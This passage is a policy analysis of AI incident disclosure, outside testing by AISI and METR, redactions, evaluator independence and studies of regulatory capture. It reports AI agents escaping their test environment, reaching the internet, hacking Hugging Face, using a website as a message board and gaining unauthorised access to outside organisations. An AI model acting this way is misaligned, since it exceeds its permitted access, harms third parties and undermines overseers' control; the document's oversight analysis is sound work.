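The main audit of 2026 covers companies' practices after they release a model. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies, assessed 13 model providers on four practices, including sharing information about how people use the models and reporting incidents and policy violations. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes progress as uneven. It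 also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly move disclosure into private channels, which can't replace public disclosure.

### The July 2026 incident

An incident is a better test of disclosure than a form, because the company has to report something it wishes had not happened. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the hack before OpenAI did. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the first days from a conference talk OpenAI gave in August.

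| Date | Who told whom | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public | Autonomous AI agents had attacked it |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | OpenAI asked for help cancelling stolen login credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | An agent had gone rogue during a security test and hacked Hugging Face |
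| 22 July | The UK government told the press | The AI Security Institute (AISI) was studying the agents' behaviour |
| 26 August | OpenAI told the public | Staff had seen warning signs in May and June |
| 4 September | Chi Onwurah, the Commons committee chair, wrote to the AI minister | She asked which reporting duties applied and whether they were adequate |

OpenAI disclosed the breach quickly, one day after it understood what had happened. It also told the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). A reporting duty could hardly have led to a warning before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know it was responsible.

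A duty to report near misses might have led OpenAI to disclose the warning signs of the Hugging Face breach sooner. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's August technical report on them. In late May, an internal team had noticed models escaping their test environment and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

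OpenAI's first announcement described a test that had gone wrong, Reuters reported in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that outsiders were calling for more detail within two days. The people who wrote the announcement may not have connected the breach with the earlier warnings. But for the next five weeks, an official who relied on the announcement could have thought that OpenAI's safeguards had failed once, without knowing that staff had seen signs of trouble and let the work continue.

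OpenAI also changed how it classified the incident. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company explains that it first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had turned to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. The first description would lead a cybersecurity agency to ask about stolen credentials, while the second would lead an AI risk body to ask whether other models behave the same way. How a company classifies an incident can therefore affect which officials look into it and what they ask.

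The AI Office had received a formal report on only one of three incidents. In September, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The activity took place in May, and independent researchers revealed it in September. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. The AI Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents but is not very clear about how serious they must be, so OpenAI may not have had to report the other two.

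In Britain, AISI had to rely on cooperation. Koopman (2026) reports in *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* that a government spokesperson said it was continuing to work with OpenAI. It is unclear whether OpenAI told the institute before it told the public. In her House of Commons letter of 4 September, Onwurah also asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering new legal requirements, and she requested a reply by 18 September.

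The EU AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and by mid-October it had sent both companies formal information requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing is still in dispute, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

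### How companies disclose selectively

A company can mislead a risk body without publishing anything false, for example by publishing late. The warnings of May and June would have been most useful in early July, when OpenAI could still have stopped the work, but by late August they were useful mainly for working out what had gone wrong.

A company can also leave out the conditions of a test. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 490 of 500 dangerous requests, without saying that 400 of them were also in its training data. The model may have learned to refuse those particular requests. It might have refused all 400 but only 90 of the 100 new ones, so its failure rate on new requests would be 10 percent rather than the 2 percent implied by the report. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with its tests.

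A company can make a promise easier to keep by changing a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous AI abilities, so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI published the revision openly and promised to announce any such relaxation. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its current framework would still miss the revision, so auditors need to keep old versions and compare them.

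Some disclosures give a conclusion without the data behind it. OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The agents' logs would help to show which account is right, but a risk body that has only the company's summary can't check them.

Finally, companies say little about models they have not released. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. The transparency index scores each company on a flagship model. For OpenAI in 2025, that was o3, which was already on sale. OpenAI could therefore have scored 100 without publishing anything about its internal models. Constantin reports that Europe's incident rules may not cover the internal model either.

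### Good reasons to withhold information

Some secrecy protects the public. A full account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and the questions and answers from a test of biological weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. A company that has been hacked may need time to fix its systems before others learn how the attackers got in. Companies also have commercial secrets, such as how they mix their training data, and may hold information from governments or other companies that they have no right to release.

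These reasons don't justify silence on everything. Wang and colleagues note that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each indicator on protecting weights. If one company can say that it has a programme to detect insider threats, its rivals can probably say the same without helping thieves.

A confidential channel to a risk body deals with much of the misuse and security problem. The developer could show officials every question and answer from a weapons test, and the body could publish the failure rate and confirm that it had seen the full results. Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, because a company has to trust officials not to leak them or take them to a rival. The public would also have to rely on the body's word, and nobody outside would have the evidence to notice if the body softened its findings to keep its access.

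A public list of confidential documents would reduce that problem. For each one, the developer could publish the title, the date, the model it concerns and the reason for keeping it secret. If the list showed that a company had sent the body a report on "test environment escapes" in June, journalists and members of Parliament could ask what the body had done about it, without seeing the technical details.

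### Whether the disclosures are true

The audits mostly measure whether a company has published something, and rarely whether what it published is true. A developer that published an inaccurate account of its safety tests could outscore one that ran better tests but published nothing. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately disclosed, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. This treats companies consistently, but an audit of this kind would also exclude evidence like the independent researchers' account of RubyGems.

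Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a good practice even when their other actions undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

A high score on a disclosure audit is weak evidence that a company is honest, and even weaker evidence that its models are safe. The items a company leaves out are more useful, because a risk body can ask for them next.

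## What outside testers have been able to see and publish

When a risk body finds a gap in a company's documents, it needs someone who can check what they leave out. Since 2023 a few outside testers have done this, at first by prompting unreleased models and more recently by working inside the companies. Nearly all of them need the companies' permission.

### What Britain's AI Security Institute tests

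In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let officials test their newest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The companies promised "early or priority access", and officials then had to work out what that meant. They asked for the model weights, which would have let them examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers, but the companies refused. Officials dropped the request because they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat window, and because they had concluded that good relations with the companies mattered more than winning the argument. They privately conceded that the request had been a mistake.

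The two sides also had to settle who could watch the tests. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, was going to test models on the companies' own computers, and a company that could see the questions might adjust its model to pass. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. AISI's testers do not type classified information into the models. To learn whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they ask it about a harmless one and judge whether the same advice would work for both.

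AISI tests whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, carry out long tasks on their own, or manipulate users. It also tries to break each model's safeguards. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch. In a joint test of a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, AISI and its American counterpart found that users could "routinely" get around the safeguards. The model was also better than any other they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research.

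These tests can find a danger but cannot rule one out, so even a tester with no conflict of interest could not certify a model as safe. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out dangers, and that outsiders with AISI's level of access could not run some of the necessary experiments. Nearly two years later, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes open questions about outside evaluators' methods and independence.

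### What the institute publishes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is known to have tested three models before launch by early 2025. AISI and the American institute published reports on two of them, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, and AISI lists both reports on its website. The public learned of the third test, of Google's Gemini Ultra, only when TIME reported it. Two of the magazine's unnamed sources said the testers had found no significant new risks.

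AISI therefore kept quiet about a result that apparently reassured it. If it published every good result, readers could treat silence about a model as a bad sign, but since it also withholds good results, they can infer very little from silence. AISI often does not disclose what it found or whether the company acted on it, citing security and intellectual property. These are fair reasons to withhold instructions for an attack, but weaker reasons to withhold the fact that a test took place.

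Totals are easier to publish than individual results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and links to a departmental annual report. The total is good evidence that the work is useful, but a customer choosing between two models would want to know which company's models had the vulnerabilities and how many the company had fixed before launch.

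AISI also both tests AI systems and helps fix them, and these two jobs can conflict. In a UK government statement on AISI's first report on AI trends, the AI minister, Narayan, described its work as testing systems with developers, finding vulnerabilities and fixing them before wide use. If AISI helps a company strengthen a safeguard and later finds that it still fails, a harsh report would criticise AISI's own advice as well as the company's product.

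It is hard to tell who decides what AISI publishes, because it does not appear to have published a rule on who signs off a report about a named model, or on what a developer may remove from a draft. Ministers answer to Parliament for AISI's work, but a Commons committee studying AI and the workforce has had trouble meeting AISI itself. In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website, the committee complained that AISI had left its July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when members would be away. This may have been only a scheduling mistake, but a body that publishes little about its findings has more need to answer questions in person.

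### The access dispute of September 2026

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that Anthropic had already declined to submit another model within the previous month. A senior American official justified the request to Politico by saying that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions when the article appeared.

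Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI got its access back after 17 days. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that AISI had kept its access to unreleased models. That was accurate about how the dispute ended but left out the gap. A developer may finish testing and release a model within a few weeks, so 17 days is a long time to go without access.

Anthropic let some outsiders test Opus 5.5 before its release. METR, an American nonprofit that assesses frontier models, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation on launch day, according to METR's *Updates*. So the reported restriction did not come from a general reluctance to give outsiders access to the model. For a few weeks, METR may have been better placed to warn about the model than the British government's testers.

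The reported reason for withholding access from AISI was that the American government wanted to look first. Nobody has shown that either company was punishing AISI for something it had published. Under the access bargain, then, a body may stay quiet to please a company and still lose its access over a quarrel between governments. If the body expects to lose access anyway, it gains less by holding back. But it could also become more careful not to upset the companies, since it now needs their help in persuading Washington.

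### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote their warning to the prime minister on 29 November 2026. The next day, Burnham read two passages of it to a parliamentary committee. The Labour MP Liam Byrne transcribed the session in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

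The prime minister's office published de Zoete and Burnikell's four-page letter that afternoon. Burnham had told the committee he would make it public, so its release depended at least partly on a politician who wanted to use it. He was launching four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies: human control, transparency by developers, independent verification and AI for good. The government might have taken longer to publish a letter that embarrassed it.

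The directors' warning did not clearly go against the companies' wishes either. Burnham told the committee that he had been talking directly to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry also thought governments needed to intervene. AISI may well have reached its view independently, from its own tests. But when a risk body agrees with the companies that supply its information about what is most worrying, an outsider cannot easily tell whether both looked at the evidence or the body adopted the companies' priorities. Information capture can make a body too alarmed about some dangers as well as too relaxed about others.

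### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements in August 2024 for access to unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TIME. Its budget at the time was about a tenth of UK AISI's. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary and says it was among the first to sign them.

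The two bodies are formally in much the same position, because each depends on agreements that companies entered voluntarily, but the American government has more bargaining power. It can regulate the companies, buy their products and hinder their business abroad. TIME suggested in early 2025 that the American institute might be better placed to secure access on its own if it had to, and the September dispute supports this. The White House apparently got American agencies the first look at new models by asking for it.

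Britain cannot copy that, because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Britain has little legal hold over the other companies. An American body such as CAISI can have its own conflicts, since a government that wants American companies to win abroad may be slow to publish their faults. But a company that dislikes what CAISI publishes will find it harder to stop cooperating than it would with a British body.

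### How evaluators moved inside the companies

METR has had more kinds of access than any other outside tester with a long public record, and the changes in the terms of that access show how quickly outside testing has developed.

| When | What METR or similar outside testers could see | What they could tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, early work on GPT-4 and Claude | Limited access to the models | Non-disclosure agreements gave METR no right to publish findings |
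| April 2025, OpenAI's o3 | Early versions and the final candidates for launch | Some findings, in OpenAI's own document and in METR's reports |
| October 2025, an Anthropic risk report | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, written answers and interviews | A review that tried to mark where it relied on private evidence |
| October 2026, Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, almost as Anthropic's own risk staff see them | METR's own assessment, after Anthropic's redactions |

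The entry for o3 draws on a survey answer OpenAI gave to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. METR conducted the October 2025 review.

Embedded evaluation is a real improvement on testing only the finished model, which cannot reveal that an earlier version behaved worse or that staff disagreed about the results. Anthropic made the case for it in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to employees. They can therefore check whether the company keeps its safety promises, which no test of the model alone could establish.

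An episode from autumn 2026 illustrates what such access can add. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, which is 1.5 percent below 2 and well within any reasonable margin of error. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

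Anthropic's public sentence was not false, and a checker with only the public report would have had no reason to question it. But an official who relied on it might have thought the company was well below the threshold. METR could correct that impression because it had seen both versions.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

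| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Six people, with company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access as the company's risk team | Each organisation works within an agreed scope |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free tokens (computing credit for running models) | The same applies to METR |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
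| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay |
| Ending the arrangement | Access rests on Anthropic's agreement | Access rests on OpenAI's agreement |

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the scope of METR's access at Anthropic. A narrow scope has some advantages, since four organisations can each examine what they know best. But if the company helps to choose the questions, perhaps nobody will examine the part that reflects worst on it. An evaluator who can open almost any internal system is more likely to find something she did not know to ask for. The test pilot's result at Boeing might have reached the regulator that way.

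Trade reporters paid most attention to Anthropic's lack of a veto. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company will not be able to block METR's conclusions. But a company that cannot block a report can still remove much of what makes it persuasive. A right to request delays can matter as much. If an assessor finds a fault on 1 May and the model goes on sale on 10 May, a two-week delay would make the report too late for anyone deciding whether to buy the model at launch.

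The redaction right had a serious effect almost at once. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the study, METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help less careful companies do the same. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

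METR used its rights well here by disclosing the redactions at the top of the page and listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to take the conclusion largely on trust. This makes METR's verdict close to what economic theory treats as unverifiable advice. The more a company redacts, the more the report's value depends on METR's own interests and judgement.

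Byrne raised these redactions with the prime minister on 30 November and asked whether the companies would accept his principles. Burnham answered that he had been speaking with them directly and that they too wanted something done. He did not explain how the government would obtain the redacted evidence.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and AISI, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office, according to METR's description of itself. It refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need a developer's fee to survive. The free tokens are a smaller benefit, but METR's research consists of testing new models, which would be much harder without early access and credit to run them.

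Anthropic named Accenture, a consultancy with thousands of corporate clients, as an embedded evaluator in September 2026. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has reasons apart from the evaluations to want good terms with Anthropic as a client and as a customer.

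Anthropic was unusually open about the problem, saying in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better and that it was paying only because neither yet existed. A month later it wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough that one client's fees might not sway it, but the team doing the work could still depend heavily on this contract. In Gujarat, auditors reported more pollution when a central fund paid them instead of the plants they audited.

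### Do testers go easy to keep their access?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it is not really independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

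Testers who depend on companies for information have a conflict of interest. To show that they soften their findings as a result, a researcher would need to compare what they published with what they would have published without that dependence. The researcher could collect the drafts that companies saw before publication and mark each later change as harsher, softer or neutral. If 60 of 100 changes made a finding softer and five made one harsher, and the evidence had not changed in between, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation. The researcher could also give the same model and logs to two teams, only one of which hopes to be invited back.

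Nobody appears to have published either kind of study, and METR's own record allows only a weak comparison. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three assessments that METR made without company involvement, all of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR assessed American models such as GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 in partnership with their developers. If METR had been harsher about the Chinese models, the reason might have been that it had no obligations to their makers, or that the models were different.

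The most direct evidence comes from METR, which ran a pilot study in early 2026 of the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI operating outside their developers' control. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its relationships with the companies had affected some of its judgement calls, and that it had left out some unflattering claims. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and the admission makes the rest of the report somewhat easier to believe. But it also means that a respected tester has confirmed that the predicted bias occurred, and readers know only the direction of that bias, not its size.

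The case also shows a gap in METR's redaction statements. In its statement on the pilot, METR says that companies redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This does not cover claims that a tester leaves out because it expects a company to object. The pilot also let companies withdraw without public disclosure, so readers cannot tell whether any company besides the four in the report started and dropped out.

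Sato, a METR staff member, gave a more reassuring account of the GPT-5 report. Sato listed the redacted material: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report that OpenAI had seen on 1 August 2025. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. That may be right, but only METR and OpenAI have the material needed to check it. Sato also thought company review was reasonable for a document that METR had not intended as formal oversight. This is a fair defence of the report, and also a good reason for a government not to treat it as an audit.

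### The public criticism of developers

METR's defenders can point to findings that were unfavorable to developers. In a review dated May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that one kind of catastrophic risk was very low. In October, METR reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps that led to changes. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

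Anthropic continued to give METR access after the critical May review. It let METR test Opus 5.5 before release in September and gave METR's team employee-like access in October. This is stronger evidence than the criticism alone. At least for these two organizations, one critical report seems unlikely to end the relationship, so METR has less reason to hold back.

This evidence has limits. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly argued for embedded evaluators and named METR as an example, so expelling METR would have been humiliating. A company that had made no such promise might behave differently. In its November criticism, METR also agreed with the main point, that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Anthropic could accept both findings. Nobody has yet seen how a company would respond if an embedded evaluator announced, a week before launch, that a model was too dangerous to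 release.

The published findings also cannot show what testers chose not to publish. In the access bargain, a body reports the findings that are important enough to be worth the risk and withholds lesser ones. A reader who sees several critical reports could then reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the tester withheld nothing. The published criticism does refute the extreme claim that access always keeps testers silent. It does not rule out the more likely problem, which METR's own account supports, that access softens some judgements.

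AISI's position is harder to assess because it publishes less. In 2025 Irving told TIME that "we want to preserve our relationships with labs", and that such a relationship was hard to avoid under a purely voluntary system. Preserving those relationships is a sensible way to keep the work going, but Irving also concedes here that AISI takes the companies' reaction into account. His remarks do not show that any finding changed.

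### Terms that would make testing easier to trust

A risk body should agree the terms of its access before it knows what it will find. The agreement could say which models it covers, how many days before release testing starts, which records testers can open and what happens if the company misses the date. AISI's first agreement left most of this open, and the companies won the argument over weights partly because officials were still negotiating after they had announced the deal. Even a precise agreement remains voluntary unless Parliament gives AISI a legal right to access. But a company would find it harder to justify breaking a published promise to provide a model 20 working days before launch than becoming less helpful.

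The body should also publish a log of refusals and redactions. For each request, the log could list the model, the date, the company's answer, the reason and the date access began. It could also state how many passages the company removed from the report and whether any of them affected the conclusions. The public learned of the September dispute through leaks to journalists. With a log, Parliament could have seen the delay without relying on an official talking to Politico, and could have asked whether the company or Washington had caused it.

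METR's right to disclose redactions is a good starting point, but the log should also record claims that testers chose to drop after discussing them with a company. In sensitive cases, the tester could file the original draft with a public body and publish only the number of entries. An inspector could later compare 20 drafts with the final reports. This would provide the missing evidence on whether testers soften their findings, without revealing how to attack a model.

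Some secrecy would still be necessary, even within the tester's own office. METR (2026) has six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a model, and they discuss it by codename. This protects companies from leaks, which are a real concern. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the secrecy also means fewer colleagues can notice when a report has become too gentle on the company. A tester could clear one person in advance to read every draft, someone who has no dealings with the company.

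Rotation would help with the social ties, as it is meant to do for resident inspectors. Replacing two of six people at a time would be better than replacing the whole team every year, which would waste months of learning. The newcomers could repeat a sample of the earlier work before they get to know the company's staff. One of OpenAI's four assessors could also occasionally check another's findings. Neither method would achieve much if the evaluators and the developers' staff still shared an office building and friends, so the body should also look at ties outside the company.

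Finally, the tested company should not control the evaluator's funding. A fund could collect a fixed contribution from each developer, whether or not the developer liked the evaluator's reports, and independent trustees could choose the evaluator and decide whether to renew its contract. A little funding already comes from governments, since both AISI and the EU's AI Office give METR money. But governments also want to attract investment, and AISI needs the developers' goodwill for its own testing. A fund that had several contributors, made long grants and published its reasons for ending them would give each contributor less power to threaten the evaluator.

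## Studies of lobbying, advice and movement of staff

Companies can also influence a risk body through the lobbyists who meet its officials, the specialists it hires and the advisers who later go to work in the industry. This influence is hard to study because much of it happens in private, and because a company that changes an official's mind may have been right. Researchers have tried interviewing insiders, classifying the content of news reports and reading laws closely.

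### What policy experts told researchers

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews about American AI policy, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy, asked which mattered most in AI, and invited additions.

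| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards certain problems, measurements or types of rule |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through money, computing power and posts |
| Information management | 9 | Holding back unwelcome facts and promoting welcome ones |
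| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and events, friendships with journalists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more than they can read |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing down the bodies that write technical standards |

Agenda-setting matters a great deal to a body that keeps a risk register because it affects which risks the register includes. A British interviewee described companies holding workshops for officials on which AI harms are important. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Officials drawn into these arguments may never ask whether they are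 discussing the right subject, even if they win some of them.

The count for information overload may be low only because of the date. In early 2024 nobody was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU, so companies had few compulsory reports to pad out.

The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The table the researchers showed the experts may have prompted some answers. The researchers chose the experts partly through their own contacts and deliberately left out ways industry influence might benefit the public. For example, a company lobbyist might have said that the same meetings were the only time anyone explained to Congress how a language model works.

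Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They would have had trouble proving it, since they named 14 different goals for AI regulation and only one, preventing harm, came up in most interviews. Most worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the older idea of capture, in which large companies welcome strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

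Wei and colleagues also collected figures showing that industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission that year were with industry. Neither figure shows that the lobbying worked, but an official who hears from industry in three meetings out of four will know its arguments much better than anyone else's.

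The paper's remedies include more technical expertise in government and civil society, research money that does not come from companies, stricter ethics rules and independent review of regulations. Wei and colleagues also want other groups to have a say earlier. One interviewee thought the most important stage comes before officials have drafted anything, because the first draft fixes the framing. For a risk body, this would mean consulting outsiders while it is still choosing its risk categories. Most interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough, and many thought no specific measure could stop officials from absorbing the industry's outlook.

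### Coding news reports and laws

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles at random from their own collection. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the British, South Korean and French AI summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances, most often attempts to shape public debate and research, or companies breaking or stretching existing laws. About half the articles also contained an argument that helped justify the companies' behaviour, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation.

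Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles in the researchers' own collection but in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. How common a mechanism seems therefore depends heavily on who picked the articles. It also depends on what reporters can find out, and private conversations between companies and officials rarely make the news.

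The coding involved a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This procedure is reasonable, but another pair of readers might have reached a different total. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking copyright law, but this alone doesn't show that it has influenced a regulator.

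Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency, which a count of news reports cannot support. The list of 27 mechanisms may be more useful than the count. A risk body could review it once a year and record which mechanisms its own staff had encountered.

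Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, looked for influence in the text of the rules. They read three EU documents: the 2019 ethics guidelines by a group of experts, the AI Act of 2024, and the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act. They coded passages on eight questions, such as what future each document presents as desirable, which risks it names and whom it makes responsible.

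Oleart and Flores Moleón describe a gradual shift towards paperwork. The 2019 guidelines warned that ethics was more than ticking boxes and covered social and environmental effects. The code of practice concentrates on technical risks and has each company write its own safety framework and define how much risk is acceptable. They conclude that the EU treats the companies as partners in governing AI and increasingly shares Silicon Valley's belief that technology can solve social problems.

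The texts show this change of emphasis but not who caused it. Officials might have copied the companies' thinking, or they might have decided that companies should do the work and take the blame if it goes wrong. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* notes that independent experts prepared the code with nearly 1,000 participants, including civil society groups, and that the EU's AI Office still enforces the law. A researcher would learn more by comparing successive drafts with what each company had asked for, as studies of public comments do. Even if a draft closely matched a company's request, officials might have chosen that wording because it was better.

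### The House of Lords inquiry and red teams

The House of Lords committee report *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) examined how these problems might affect British policy and concluded that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". The committee was concerned about lobbying and about officials who lack technical knowledge and rely on a narrow group of private experts. It separately warned about groupthink, in which one view becomes dominant because nobody systematically challenges it.

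The committee still wanted officials to work closely with industry, since most of the expertise is there. It recommended extra safeguards for DSIT and for regulators:

- red teams, which are groups assigned to attack a proposal before anyone adopts it
- criticism from outside experts as a normal part of making policy
- more technical training for officials
- measuring how new policies and standards affect competition
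- publishing proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation.

The government replied in April 2024 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Government Response*, 2024). In a letter of 2 May, the committee's chair, Tina Stowell (2024), praised some of the government's work as far-sighted but criticised its lack of action to guard against capture in important public bodies, as Computer Weekly reported.

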